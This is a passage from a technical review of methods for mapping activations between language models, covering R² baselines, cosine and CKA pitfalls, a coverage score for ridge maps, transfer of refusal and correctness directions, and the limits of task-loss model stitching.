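Shuffling within a task gives the wrong baseline for a cross-task score. A ridge map fitted to shuffled pairs finds no real relation, so it predicts roughly the average of its fitting data plus some noise. On new items from the same task, that average is nearly right, and the score is just below zero. This explains the scores of −0.27 and −0.22 in *Thinking in Different Spaces*. On the other task, the same shuffled map would miss the offset too. Comparing a real map's cross-task score with a within-task shuffle therefore penalizes only the real map for the offset. A fair baseline would shuffle the pairs from task A, refit the map, and test it on task B.

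### Applying the baselines to nine tasks

In the nine-task study, maps fitted on one task had an average R² of −1.94 on the other eight, measured halfway up the models, while shuffled maps averaged −1.44. This gap does not by itself show that maps do active harm on new tasks, because Armstrong and colleagues fitted the shuffled maps on prompts from all nine tasks. The shuffled maps could therefore learn the overall mean, whereas the only mean a single-task map could learn was its own task's.

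The published scores are enough to estimate the missing baseline. Assume that a shuffled map predicts only the overall mean, and that the activations have the same variance V on every task. The score of −1.44 then means that a task's average lies, in squared distance, 1.44V from the overall mean. For K tasks, the average squared distance between two different task means is 2K/(K − 1) times as large. With K = 9,

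2 × 9/8 × 1.44 = 3.24.

So a map that predicted only the fitting task's mean would score about −3.2 on another task. This is an estimate, not a published result. It suggests that the single-task maps, which scored −1.94, did considerably better than such a map. The same calculation works at the other depths.

| Relative depth | Shuffled map (published) | Fitting task's mean (estimated) | Single-task map on other tasks (published) | Estimated reduction in squared error |
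|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.67 | −3.8 | −1.82 | 41% |
| 0.5 | −1.44 | −3.2 | −1.94 | 31% |
| 0.75 | −1.07 | −2.4 | −1.53 | 26% |
| 0.9 | −1.08 | −2.4 | −1.34 | 32% |
| 1 | −1.18 | −2.7 | −1.65 | 27% |

Both assumptions are only approximate. Shuffled maps add some noise, so part of the −1.44 may not be due to distance between tasks. If noise accounted for 0.25 of it, about as much as the within-task shuffles lowered the score in the earlier study, the estimate would be −2.7, and the maps would still beat it. Unequal variances could also change the result, but they affect only half of the estimate, because the other half, −1.62, follows from the shuffled score alone.

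Maps fitted on eight tasks and tested on the ninth need a different baseline, the mean of those eight tasks. Its score should be (9/8)² times the shuffled score, or about −1.8 halfway through the models' layers. This estimate doesn't require equal variances. The published score is −0.62, so these maps cut the squared error by roughly 43% relative to that baseline. They are still worse than guessing the new task's own average, which matters to anyone who wants to use the predicted activations directly.

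The improvement in the averages might come from a map tracking some of the differences between new items, or only from its average prediction shifting part of the way toward the new task. Telling these apart requires a score that excludes the offset.

### Scoring a map without the offset

The simplest correction is to subtract the average prediction from each prediction and the average real activation from each real activation, separately for each test task, and then compute R². The scikit-learn function `explained_variance_score` does this. In the one-dimensional example, predicting A's mean now scores 0 instead of −4, and tracking every item while missing the offset scores 1 instead of −3. The mirrored predictions still score −3. Researchers should still report ordinary R² alongside this score, because a missed offset is a real error.

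Subtracting the training data's mean instead would leave the offset in place on a new task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), for example, centers its validation and test activations this way, which avoids leaking test data into the fit and works well when the training and test data come from the same task.

The corrected score uses the average of the test activations, so it diagnoses a failure without fixing it. To fix it, a researcher can keep the weights W and refit only the constant b:

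1. Run both models on m unlabeled items from the new task, and keep those items out of the test set.
2. Average the source activations and the target activations over the m items.
3. Set b to the target average minus W times the source average.
4. Test the adjusted map on the remaining items.

This takes few items. If E is the explained variance, the expected R² after refitting b on m items is about 1 − (1 − E)(1 + 1/m). With E = 0.3, ten items give 0.23 and fifty give 0.29. Hawinkel and colleagues derived the same factor, 1 + 1/m, for using an average as the prediction. The matching baseline predicts the target average of those m items and scores about −1/m.

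If the refitted map does nearly as well as a map fitted on the new task, the main problem was the constant. If it scores around zero, a low r means the map doesn't track the new items, while a higher r with a large s means it tracks them but exaggerates their differences, which a single scaling factor might correct.

How much an offset matters depends on how the map is used. Translating a steering direction doesn't use the constant b, so a map with the wrong b can still translate one well. An offset matters more for a probe with a fixed threshold, because it may push every item to the same side of the threshold. Replacing the target's activation with a translated one passes the whole error to the later layers.

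### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. It can be very high for largely unrelated activations, because the activations of one model often share a large common component.

Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 5 and an item-specific vector of length 1, and all these vectors are perpendicular. The activations for two unrelated items then have a cosine of 25/26, or 0.96. A map that ignores its input and always returns the shared vector gets 5/√26, or 0.98, for every item. In such a space, a reported cosine of 0.97 would be little evidence that a map had captured anything specific to each item.

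Real activations can be more extreme than this. Cárdenas Piepereit averaged activations over all the tokens in a text and found cosines close to 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random ones. One very large activation near the start of the text dominated the average, so he excluded the first position. A more general way to remove a shared component is to subtract the test task's average activation from both the predictions and the real activations. In the example above, this lowers the cosine between unrelated items from 0.96 to roughly zero.

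Cosine ignores length even after averages are subtracted. Zhang and Xin inserted translated activations into Pythia that had a cosine near 0.97 with the real ones after normalization, but their average length was about 0.85, compared with 68.7 for Pythia's own activations. The mismatch was unsurprising because their map predicted activations scaled to length 1, but the cosine could not have revealed it.

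### Retrieval accuracy

A shared component is less of a problem for retrieval, because all the candidates contain it. A map that always returned the same vector would perform only at chance.

The score depends heavily on the size of the pool. If each wrong candidate had the same independent chance of ranking above the right one, 50% accuracy with 20 candidates would become 72% with 10 and 3% with 100. In practice the change is smaller, because some items translate well and others badly, but accuracies from pools of different sizes are still not comparable. Scores based on few test items are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 45% that Cárdenas Piepereit measured on 20 questions runs from 25% to 65%.

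Scores also depend on which candidates are in the pool. If the pool contains ten items from each of ten tasks, a map that identifies only an item's task will pick the right item 10% of the time, ten times the chance level of 1%. Drawing all the candidates from one task removes this advantage.

A map can have 100% retrieval accuracy and a strongly negative R², because large errors don't always change which candidate is nearest. Multiplying every prediction by 100 doesn't change it if the candidate vectors have similar lengths, and neither does adding an offset perpendicular to the differences between candidates. Such errors may be acceptable for matching texts across models, but not for inserting the predictions into the target model.

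### Indices that fit no map

Scores such as CKA compare two sets of activations without fitting a map, so they cannot test whether a map transfers. To compute linear CKA, a researcher subtracts each model's average activation, builds a table for each model of the dot products between its activations for every pair of items, and takes the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating one model's activations or rescaling them all equally leaves the result unchanged.

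Stretching one direction of a representation changes CKA, even though a linear map could undo the stretch exactly. If the source varies equally in two directions and the target is a copy with one of them stretched tenfold, a linear map has an R² of 1, but CKA is only 0.71.

CKA can also be high when models agree on little besides which task an item comes from. The CKA of 0.84 in the nine-task study fell to 0.01 when Armstrong and colleagues shuffled the pairs, which shows that the models do agree but not what they agree on. By the estimate above, differences between task averages make up about 59% of the variance in that pool. Consistent agreement on those averages could produce the same score in an artificial case with the same share, where the nine task averages are equally far apart and items within each task vary evenly in 20 other directions. Two models that agree only on the layout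 of the task averages, and have unrelated activations within every task, would also reach a CKA of about 0.84 there. The real models clearly agree on more than that, since maps between them predict held-out items within a task. But a pooled CKA does not measure that agreement separately, so researchers should also compute CKA within each task.

A few coordinates with very large values can distort CKA further. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 and found a CKA of 0.013 to 0.015, but 0.81 to 0.82 for versions of the same networks with random weights. The overlap between nearest neighbors was higher for the trained models, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. He attributes the CKA result to the large coordinates, which have more influence in the trained models.

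### What each measure misses

| Measure | Score with no information about individual items | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| R² against the test task's mean | 0 or below, and far below if the offset is large | Whether the error comes from the offset, the scale or poor tracking |
| R² after removing each task's mean | About 0 | A missed offset |
| Cosine similarity | Close to 1 if the activations share a large component | Errors of length, and often the differences between items |
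| Cosine similarity after removing each task's mean | About 0 | Errors of length and a missed offset |
| Retrieval accuracy | 1 divided by the pool size, or more if the pool mixes tasks | Errors of scale, some offsets, and any error too small to change the nearest candidate |
| CKA | Possibly high if the pool mixes tasks | Whether one map works across tasks, and whether the models agree within each task |
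| Nearest-neighbor overlap | Above chance if the pool mixes tasks | Whether one map works across tasks, and how distant groups of items lie relative to one another |

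## Checking whether the fitting data covered the new task

If a map still predicts badly on a new task after a researcher refits its constant, the first thing to check is the fitting data. The two models may correspond well on the new task, but along directions in which the fitting prompts hardly varied. Ridge regression treats such directions predictably, so a researcher can look for them using only the source model.

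### What ridge regression does with a missing direction

Let X be a table with one row per fitting prompt, containing that prompt's source activation minus the average source activation. Let Y be the matching table for the target. The ridge solution is

W = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits the source's activation space into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, along which the fitting prompts' positions are uncorrelated. Each direction comes with a number sᵢ. Its square is the variation along vᵢ, meaning the sum of the prompts' squared deviations in that direction. Wherever sᵢ is above zero, the map sends vᵢ to

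Wvᵢ = sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ) × (YᵀXvᵢ / sᵢ²).

The part in brackets is the ordinary least squares answer, which has no penalty on large weights, and the fraction in front shrinks it. The map keeps 99% of that answer when the variation along vᵢ is 99 times λ, and half when the variation equals λ. If the fitting prompts never varied along vᵢ, then Xvᵢ is zero and the map sends vᵢ to zero.

On a new task, the map gives identical predictions for items that differ only along a direction missing from the fitting data. If the new task's average differs from the fitting task's along that direction, the map misses that offset too. In the extreme case, it predicts the fitting task's average for every item.

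A small fitting set leaves out many directions, because activations from n prompts can vary in at most n − 1 directions. The maps that failed between TruthfulQA and GSM8K were each fitted on 200 questions. Llama-3-70B has 8,192 numbers per activation, so its activations had no variation in at least 7,993 perpendicular directions. This does no harm if the new task doesn't use those directions either, but a researcher can't tell from the fitting data whether it does.

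Adding more prompts of the same kind helps with directions in which those prompts vary only slightly, because the variation is summed over prompts and roughly doubles when the number of prompts doubles. It does little for a direction in which that kind of prompt never varies.

### The coverage score

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong and colleagues turn this shrinkage into a score. They start from a direction δ in the source model, defined as the difference between its average activations on two kinds of prompt, such as positive and negative reviews. The score is the share of δ's length that survives the shrinkage:

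c = ‖Sδ‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

A score of 1 means the fitting data cover the direction fully, and 0 means they don't cover it at all. The calculation uses the source's activations and the penalty λ. It needs no labels from the target, and the target's activations affect the score only through the choice of λ.

Suppose λ = 1 and the fitting data have a variation of 100 along one source axis and 0.1 along another. The direction to carry is the unit vector δ = (0.6, 0.8), which lies mostly along the poorly covered axis. The researcher then adds prompts that raise the variation on that axis from 0.1 to 10.

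| Axis | Part of δ | Variation | Share kept | Part that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 100 | 0.990 | 0.594 |
| Second, original data | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| Second, with added prompts | 0.8 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.727 |

Coverage is √(0.594² + 0.073²) = 0.60 with the original data and √(0.594² + 0.727²) = 0.94 with the added prompts. The change of angle matters more than the loss of length, because researchers usually rescale a carried direction before using it. If the target were an exact rotated copy of the source, the carried direction would be 46° from the correct one with the original data and about 2° from it with the added prompts.

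Armstrong and colleagues also prove a bound on this angle. Let A be the true linear relation between the models, and let θ be the angle between the carried direction and the target's own. Then

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖Aδ‖.

Here ‖A‖ is the most that A stretches any direction, so κ measures how weakly A transmits δ compared with the direction it transmits best. It is never less than 1. The proof rests on several assumptions:

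- The target's activations equal Ax + b plus noise, with the same A and b on the fitting prompts and on the prompts that define the direction.
- The noise averages to zero whatever the source activation is, and the bound applies to the directions averaged over that noise.
- The comparison comes before any rescaling of the translated activations to length 1, a step that the experiments did include.

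The first assumption, that a single linear relation already holds on the new task, is the most important because it is often what a researcher wants to find out. The bound therefore shows how missing coverage would affect two models that do correspond, but not whether they correspond.

The bound is also loose. In the example, where κ = 1, it allows angles of up to 53° and 20°, while the true angles are 46° and 2°. With κ = 2, it places no limit on the angle until coverage passes 0.87. Since κ depends on the unknown relation A, nobody can calculate the bound for a particular pair of models.

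### Nine tasks and 110 pairs of models

The main evidence for the coverage explanation is the nine-task study in the same paper. It used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, which make 110 ordered pairs. The tasks included TruthfulQA, GSM8K, science questions, professional law, Python programming problems, and a set of questions in both English and Spanish. Each task supplied 600 prompts for fitting and 200 for testing, and the researchers repeated the split five times. Halfway up the models, the average scores were:

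| Fitting data | Test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts from one task | The same task | 0.48 |
| 600 prompts from one task | The other eight tasks | −1.94 |
| 600 prompts from each of nine tasks | All nine tasks | 0.47 |
| 600 prompts spread over nine tasks | All nine tasks | 0.27 |
| 600 prompts from each of eight tasks | The ninth task | −0.62 |

Alignments also usually failed between tasks here, with negative scores for 90% of the 72 combinations of fitting task and test task. Fitting on TruthfulQA and testing on GSM8K again gave the worst score, −3.82, which was almost the same as in the earlier study even though this one used a different set of models and three times as many fitting questions.

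Adding the missing tasks to the fitting data removed the failure. One map fitted on all nine tasks did about as well as nine separate maps. The largest gap was on the programming problems, where it scored 0.12 lower than the single-task map. The amount of data per task also mattered. The size-matched mixture, which had less data from each task, scored only 0.27.

But fitting on 4,800 prompts from eight varied tasks gave a negative score on the ninth, which was left out. Part of that shortfall is a missed offset, but variety still did not make up for the lack of data from the task itself. The published score may also be too high, because two of the nine held-out tasks were not really new. When the researchers left out the English questions, the Spanish versions stayed in the fitting data, and vice versa.

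### Carrying directions with and without task prompts

R² measures fit across the whole activation, but a transferred probe or steering direction depends on only part of it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore transferred three kinds of direction between the models and measured recovery, which is the transferred direction's effect as a fraction of the effect of the target model's own direction.

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. To test it, the researchers added it to the target's activations and counted how often the target then refused harmless requests. A correctness direction is the activation after a right answer minus the average activation after wrong answers to the same question, averaged over 50 labeled questions. The researchers used it to choose among possible answers on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge,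 a set of school science questions. On both datasets, recovery is the share of the improvement over the target's ordinary accuracy, which is measured by picking the answer to which the target assigns the highest probability. The third tool was a probe for the sentiment of film reviews.

The table gives average recovery, with average coverage in brackets. "General questions" means the 5,400 questions from all nine tasks.

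| Fitting data | Induced refusal | ARC gain | TruthfulQA gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K only | 2% (0.46) | −66% (0.31) | 15% (0.32) |
| General questions | 54% (0.88) | 16% (0.58) | 77% (0.64) |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% (0.96) | 73% (0.77) | 82% (0.73) |
| General questions and task prompts | 102% (0.995) | 88% (0.83) | 98% (0.93) |

The task prompts were unlabeled harmful and harmless instructions for the refusal direction, and unlabeled questions followed by possible answers for the correctness direction. None appeared in the test or in the set that defined the direction. Random directions of the same size induced almost no refusal, so the carried directions did not work merely by disturbing the target. The sentiment probe followed the same pattern. With the general map, it was 7.8 percentage points less accurate than the target's own probe, but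 it was equally accurate once the fitting data included 256 reviews.

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions raised recovery from 54% to 102%, and adding more made no difference. The shrinkage formula suggests that so few were enough because they add at least 8g² to the variation along the direction to be carried, where g is the distance between the two kinds of instruction. Right and wrong answers to the same question differ more subtly, and recovery on ARC rose gradually, from 43% with ten added questions to 65% with 25, 77% with 50 and 88% with 200. With only ten, recovery depended heavily on which questions were chosen, and its average over all pairs ranged from 14% to 65% across five random draws.

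A map fitted on the task prompts alone recovered 101% of induced refusal, 87% of the ARC gain and 99% of the TruthfulQA gain. Adding the 5,400 general questions to the task prompts gave no measurable improvement. Adding task prompts therefore repairs a map for that task, but the results don't show whether the map will work on the next one.

### Why 600 ARC questions did not cover ARC answers

The general questions already included 600 from ARC, yet the general map recovered only 16% of the ARC gain, with an interval from −23% to 46%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the fitting prompts, which ended before any answer. The prompts varied from one question to another but contained no variation between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The correctness direction, which applies to the activation after a question and a possible answer, consists of that second kind of variation,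 because subtracting the wrong answers from the right one largely cancels whatever comes from the question.

A dataset's name is a poor guide to whether it covers the new task, because the fitting data have to match that task in format and token position as well as subject.

This explanation seems incomplete, though. The general questions also included 600 questions from TruthfulQA, without their answers. Coverage was nearly the same for the two datasets, at 0.58 and 0.64, but recovery was 16% on one and 77% on the other.

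Much of this gap comes from where the recovery scale starts. Averaged over the target models, ordinary accuracy was about 57% on ARC and 38% on TruthfulQA, and the targets' own directions raised these to 79% and 76%. A useless direction therefore falls much further below the starting point on ARC. Random directions scored −150% there, compared with −6% on TruthfulQA. If the scale instead starts at the random direction's score, the general map recovers roughly

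(16 + 150) / (100 + 150) = 66% on ARC and (77 + 6) / (100 + 6) = 78% on TruthfulQA.

These are estimates from averages, but they fit the two coverage scores much better than 16% and 77% do. The general map carried over a good part of the ARC direction, though not enough to improve much on the target's ordinary accuracy.

### How far to trust the score

Across more than 16,000 combinations of models, fitting data and random seed, coverage and recovery rose together, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 for refusal and for both correctness directions, but only 0.45 for the sentiment probe. For refusal, the relation looked like a threshold. With coverage of at least 0.95, carried directions recovered 99% on average, and 94% of them recovered at least 80%. With coverage below 0.8, they recovered 4%.

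These cutoffs should not be applied to other directions, because the general map covered the TruthfulQA direction at only 0.64 and still recovered 77% of that direction's gain. Most of the refusal results below 0.8 probably come from the GSM8K map, whose coverage averaged 0.46, since every other kind of fitting data averaged at least 0.88. If so, the low end of the threshold reflects one very narrow dataset more than a gradual reduction in coverage.

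A low score can also be a false alarm, because shrinking a direction changes where it points only if some parts shrink more than others. If the map shrinks every part to 70% of its length, coverage is 0.7, but the result still points the right way and rescaling restores it completely.

The coverage score's main weakness is that it doesn't identify which pairs of models will work. Among refusal results from the general map, the correlation between coverage and recovery across pairs was −0.05. This is expected, because coverage describes the source's activations and hardly depends on the target, while recovery depended heavily on the target. Average refusal recovery with the general map ranged from 12% for directions carried into Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for those carried into Gemma-2-2B. ARC with task prompts was an exception, with a correlation of 0.71, because larger source models had both better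 coverage and better recovery. A researcher can use coverage to detect that the fitting data are inadequate for a given direction, but needs a test that involves the target to choose between models.

If unlabeled prompts from the new task are available for both models, the map's R² on the prompts that define the direction is a simpler alternative to coverage, and it tracked recovery about as well.

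### Checking a whole task

Armstrong and colleagues tested the score only on single directions. The same arithmetic extends to a whole task, for someone who wants to translate complete activations:

1. Run the source model on the new task, reading the activations at the token where the map will be used, and subtract their average. Call the resulting table X_new.
2. Compute ‖X_new S‖² / ‖X_new‖², where each norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is the share of the new task's variation that survives the shrinkage.
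3. Compute the same share for unused items from the fitting task. It will be below 1 there too, and it is the fair comparison.
4. Compute the coverage of the offset, using the difference between the source's averages on the two tasks as δ.
5. Add unlabeled pairs from the new task to the fitting data, refit the map, and test it on other items from that task. Compare it with a map fitted on the new task alone.

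The first four steps take little effort because they need only the source model and the existing map. The fifth is more conclusive. If the refitted map matches the one fitted on the new task alone, and both score well, the original failure came from the fitting data. If even the map fitted on the new task scores badly with plenty of data, better coverage won't help. If the original map fails on a task that the fitting data covered well, that also points to a different cause.

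### Do the tasks occupy separate subspaces?

*Thinking in Different Spaces* inferred from the negative R² between TruthfulQA and GSM8K that verbal and arithmetic reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions at right angles to each other). The researchers did not fit a single map on both tasks or measure the angles between subspaces. The later paper instead attributes the same scores to extrapolation beyond the fitting data.

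The two explanations can both be true. If two tasks vary along perpendicular directions, a map fitted on one sends the other's directions to zero because the fitting data didn't cover them. As shown earlier, a single map can also work well for two such tasks, so the success of the nine-task map is what we would expect if the tasks used separate subspaces.

The shared map lost only 0.01 on average, which rules out serious conflict, where two tasks need different translations of the same source directions. It lost 0.12 on programming problems, so there may be some conflict there, though the shared penalty λ could also explain that loss.

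Separate subspaces are also hard to reconcile with the earlier paper's claim of active interference, because interference requires directions that both tasks use. A map fitted in a subspace perpendicular to the new task's would not pick up the differences between the new items, so it would return much the same vector for all of them.

To help check whether the fitting data covered the new task, a researcher could find the main directions in which the source representations vary on each task and compute the principal angles between the two sets. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other. These angles need a baseline because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average angle of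 about 88.7° between small random subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions, so an angle of 85° between two tasks would show slightly more overlap than chance. Comparing two halves of the same task's data would give a baseline for high overlap.

Neither of the two mapping papers reports such angles, and the coverage scores can't replace them because they could be partly chance. The GSM8K map's coverage of the other directions averaged 0.30 to 0.46, whereas it should have been near zero if arithmetic were perpendicular to everything else. But 600 prompts span up to 599 directions, and a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would have about 0.38 of its length inside that span before any shrinkage.

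Other researchers have measured overlap between subspaces inside single models, with mixed results:

- *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) trained probes for several semantic domains in Llama3-8B. The subspaces that the probes used were largely disjoint, except for some overlap between spatial and ordinal relations.
- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the four main directions that separate contrasting texts in each of several domains. The overlap between code and medicine, finance or sports was 0.41 to 0.80, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. Random ones would score about 0.001.
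- *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) looked for the subspaces in which a Llama model stores the quantities it needs for sums over cyclic concepts. Subspaces for the same quantity in different tasks overlapped well above chance around the layers that do the calculation.

These studies chose their directions in different ways, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A probe needs only a direction that predicts its label, so two probes can end up in different subspaces even if the model represents both domains similarly. None of the three studies measured all the variation within a task, which a map between models depends on. Their results make it unlikely that different subjects always occupy perpendicular subspaces, but it is still unknown whether TruthfulQA and GSM8K do.

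### Is the relation between the models curved?

A linear map might also fail because the true relation between the two models' representations is nonlinear. A straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well and be badly wrong further along it. Adding data from further along would then help only by producing a compromise between the two stretches. Armstrong and colleagues looked for curvature in two ways.

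The researchers first fitted a kernel map, which can capture nonlinear relationships. It predicts the average target activation plus a weighted sum of corrections, one for each fitting prompt. Each correction shrinks as the new activation gets further from that prompt's activation. Fitted on all nine tasks, the kernel map improved R² by 0.05 to 0.07 over the linear map, depending on depth. The researchers suspected that this gain came from scaling all activations to length 1, which places them on a curved surface, so they repeated the comparison with unscaled activations. The gain hardly changed, so the relationship between the two models' activations does seem to be slightly nonlinear.

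They then fitted a separate linear map for each test prompt, using only its nearest neighbors among the fitting prompts. If the relation were strongly curved, these local maps should have had lower error than one global map. With 25 to 400 neighbors, their error was higher. With 800 to 1,600 neighbors, they roughly matched the global map, reducing its error of 0.16 to 0.46 by at most 0.02.

Curvature also fails to explain the weak results with carried directions. Fitted on the general questions, the kernel map recovered 54% of induced refusal, 27% of the ARC gain and 74% of the TruthfulQA gain, which is no consistent improvement on the linear map. (These kernel results come from a single random seed.)

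Both tests apply only where there is fitting data. Far from all the fitting prompts, the kernel map's corrections shrink to zero and it predicts the average, much as a ridge map does along a direction missing from the fitting data. The tests therefore support a single, nearly linear relation across the nine tasks, but provide little evidence about a tenth.

### Evidence from other groups

The same group at the University of Houston made the original claim of orthogonal subspaces and produced the strongest evidence for the coverage explanation. Independent studies provide less direct evidence on the question.

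The most useful paper on this is *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which fitted ridge maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 Wikipedia passages, made up of 6,400 sentences and the first half of each. The maps' R² was 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out Wikipedia text, but 0.13 to 0.26 on TruthfulQA questions with answers and 0.23 to 0.47 on Yelp reviews.

Every score fell on the new texts, but none became negative, whereas fitting on eight question datasets and testing on a ninth gave −0.62. Ordinary prose may cover more directions than a collection of exam questions, or complete answers and reviews may resemble Wikipedia sentences more than one kind of exam question resembles another. The studies also used different models and layers, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

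The directions carried through these maps mostly worked. Probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, and steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The researchers acknowledge that part of the loss in steering may come from the maps' poorer fit on the new texts, but they didn't refit the maps with TruthfulQA or Yelp text, so they didn't test whether better coverage would have recovered the loss.

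Very large fitting sets do not seem to raise accuracy much further. *SharedSAE* (2026) fitted ridge maps on 1.7 million token positions, and the maps explained 61% of the variance on average across 12 ordered pairs of models. That is within the range of the Wikipedia maps, which used less than a hundredth as many examples. However, the models differ, and neither figure measures transfer to a new task.

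Two studies hint that coverage matters. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred directions that make a model reply in a particular language, and these tended to work better for more frequent languages. Missing coverage of rare languages in the fitting data could explain this pattern, but so could weaker representations of those languages in either model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted its maps on text similar to the models' own training data because activations depend heavily on the dataset. This choice reflects a similar concern about coverage, but the study did not test whether coverage affects transfer.

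Fitting data that matches the new task's format may sometimes be enough, even if it doesn't cover the task's subject. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between models only on harmless tool-use requests. A safety direction transferred through these maps reduced unsafe tool calls by 7.65 and 35.15 percentage points in two of three pairs of models.

The closest independent counterpart to the nine-task result is the refit by Gabriel and colleagues, in which examples of code and non-English text repaired most of the failure on those categories. The agreement is more persuasive because the refit used a different kind of map, but less precise because it used a more lenient score and far fewer texts. Both the refit and the Houston study show that data from a task repair the map for that task. Their main shared limitation is that neither found a fitting set broad enough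 to make such data unnecessary.

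## Checking whether the map fitted the task instead of the other model

A map fitted only to produce right answers on a task (task-loss matching) can do well even if the two models represent the task in unrelated ways. There is then no reason to expect the map to work on another task, and fitting it on broad data does not help.

This problem mainly affects maps fitted by model stitching. It applies less to the maps that collapsed between TruthfulQA and GSM8K, because Armstrong and colleagues fitted those to activations without labels.

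### How model stitching works

1. Take two trained networks and freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each network. Keep the source's layers up to that point and the target's layers after it.
3. Insert a small trainable map between the two halves. It usually applies the same matrix and constant to every token of a text, or to every position in an image.
4. Fit the map and change nothing else.
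5. Measure the joined network's accuracy on held-out examples and compare it with the target's own accuracy.

There are two common ways to do step 4. Let f(x) be the source's activation for input x, g(x) the target's activation, T the map, and h the target's remaining layers. Direct matching minimizes the average of

‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖²,

while task-loss matching minimizes the average of

L(h(T(f(x))), label),

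where L is a penalty for wrong answers. The target's own activation g(x) does not appear in the second formula, so the map can send the target any activation that leads to the right answer, including one the target would never produce itself. Some researchers use the target's own output in place of the label, which brings g(x) back in only through the target's final answers.

The task loss can be very easy to satisfy. Suppose the task has ten classes and the source's activations form a tight cluster for each class. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a linear map plus a constant can send the ten cluster centers to any ten points, as long as no center is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). If each center lands where h assigns the right class, the joined network will classify nearly everything correctly, whatever the source used to form its clusters.

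If the map feeds directly into the target's final linear classifier, the target contributes nothing. The classifier computes Cz + c, where C has ten rows. With the map Wx + b in front of it, it computes CWx plus a constant. If the rows of C are independent, W can be chosen to make CW equal any ten-row matrix, so task-loss matching here is the same as training a new linear classifier on the source's activations. The same problem arises at the last layer of a language model that chooses between answers A, B, C and D, because only four rows of its output matrix affect the choice.

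### High accuracy between layers that do different jobs

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. Task-loss matching kept nearly all of the target's accuracy at most layers of a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. Direct matching did worse, and accuracy collapsed at several layers.

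Csiszárik and colleagues started task-loss matching from the direct solution. During training, the joined network's predictions improved but R² fell. Some fall was inevitable, because the direct solution already had the best possible R² on the fitting data. They took the overall result as a sign that direct matching doesn't account for what the target's later layers need. But the map may also have gained accuracy by producing activations outside the region where the target's activations normally lie.

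Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested this possibility in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They joined every layer to every other layer, within one network and between networks of the same design. A sensible similarity score should be highest when a layer is joined to itself, or to the layer at the same depth in the other network. The table shows how often this happened.

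| Comparison | Guessing | Task-loss matching | Direct matching, scored by distance | Direct matching, scored by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 63.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Within one ViT-Ti | 8.3% | 24.17% | 100% | 100% |
| Between two ResNet-18s | 12.5% | 35.28% | 92.50% | 66.39% |
| Between two ViT-Tis | 8.3% | 10.00% | 25.19% | 11.85% |

Direct matching was bound to pass the test within one network, since leaving a layer's activations unchanged gives an error of zero. Task-loss matching started from that solution but often ranked another layer higher, partly because distant layers could also reach excellent accuracy, so small differences decided the ranking. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, had already reported similarly high accuracies in small ResNets, which were unexpected. Early layers detect generic patterns and late ones separate the classes,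 so equally high accuracy for both is weak evidence that two layers correspond. Between vision transformers, none of these scores reliably identified the matching layer.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the translated activations looked like the target's own. They trained a detector for each layer to recognize unfamiliar activations, then measured how well it separated the translated activations from the native ones. A score of 0.5 means the detector cannot separate them, and 1 means it separates them completely. After task-loss matching, many scores were close to 1 even though the joined network classified accurately. In the vision transformers, this happened even between layers at the same depth. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the translated activations looked native.

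### Joining networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to tell apart ten plain patches of color and another to recognize handwritten digits in grayscale. They fitted a map from the color network's representations to the digit network's by task loss, so that the digit network's output "3", for instance, would stand for one of the colors. The joined network classified 100% of new color patches correctly at every layer they tried, while the digit network's accuracy on digits was 99.0%. The color patches contained no shapes, so the map succeeded even though the two networks could not have been using the same features.

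Next, they replaced the source network with random vectors grouped into clusters. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs classified these vectors with below 5% accuracy when they entered before its first or second block, 96.59% when they entered before the third, and 100% when they entered later. The same network gets 76.13% on real ImageNet photographs, but the figures aren't directly comparable because tight clusters are easier to classify. The result still shows that a high score doesn't require a source model.

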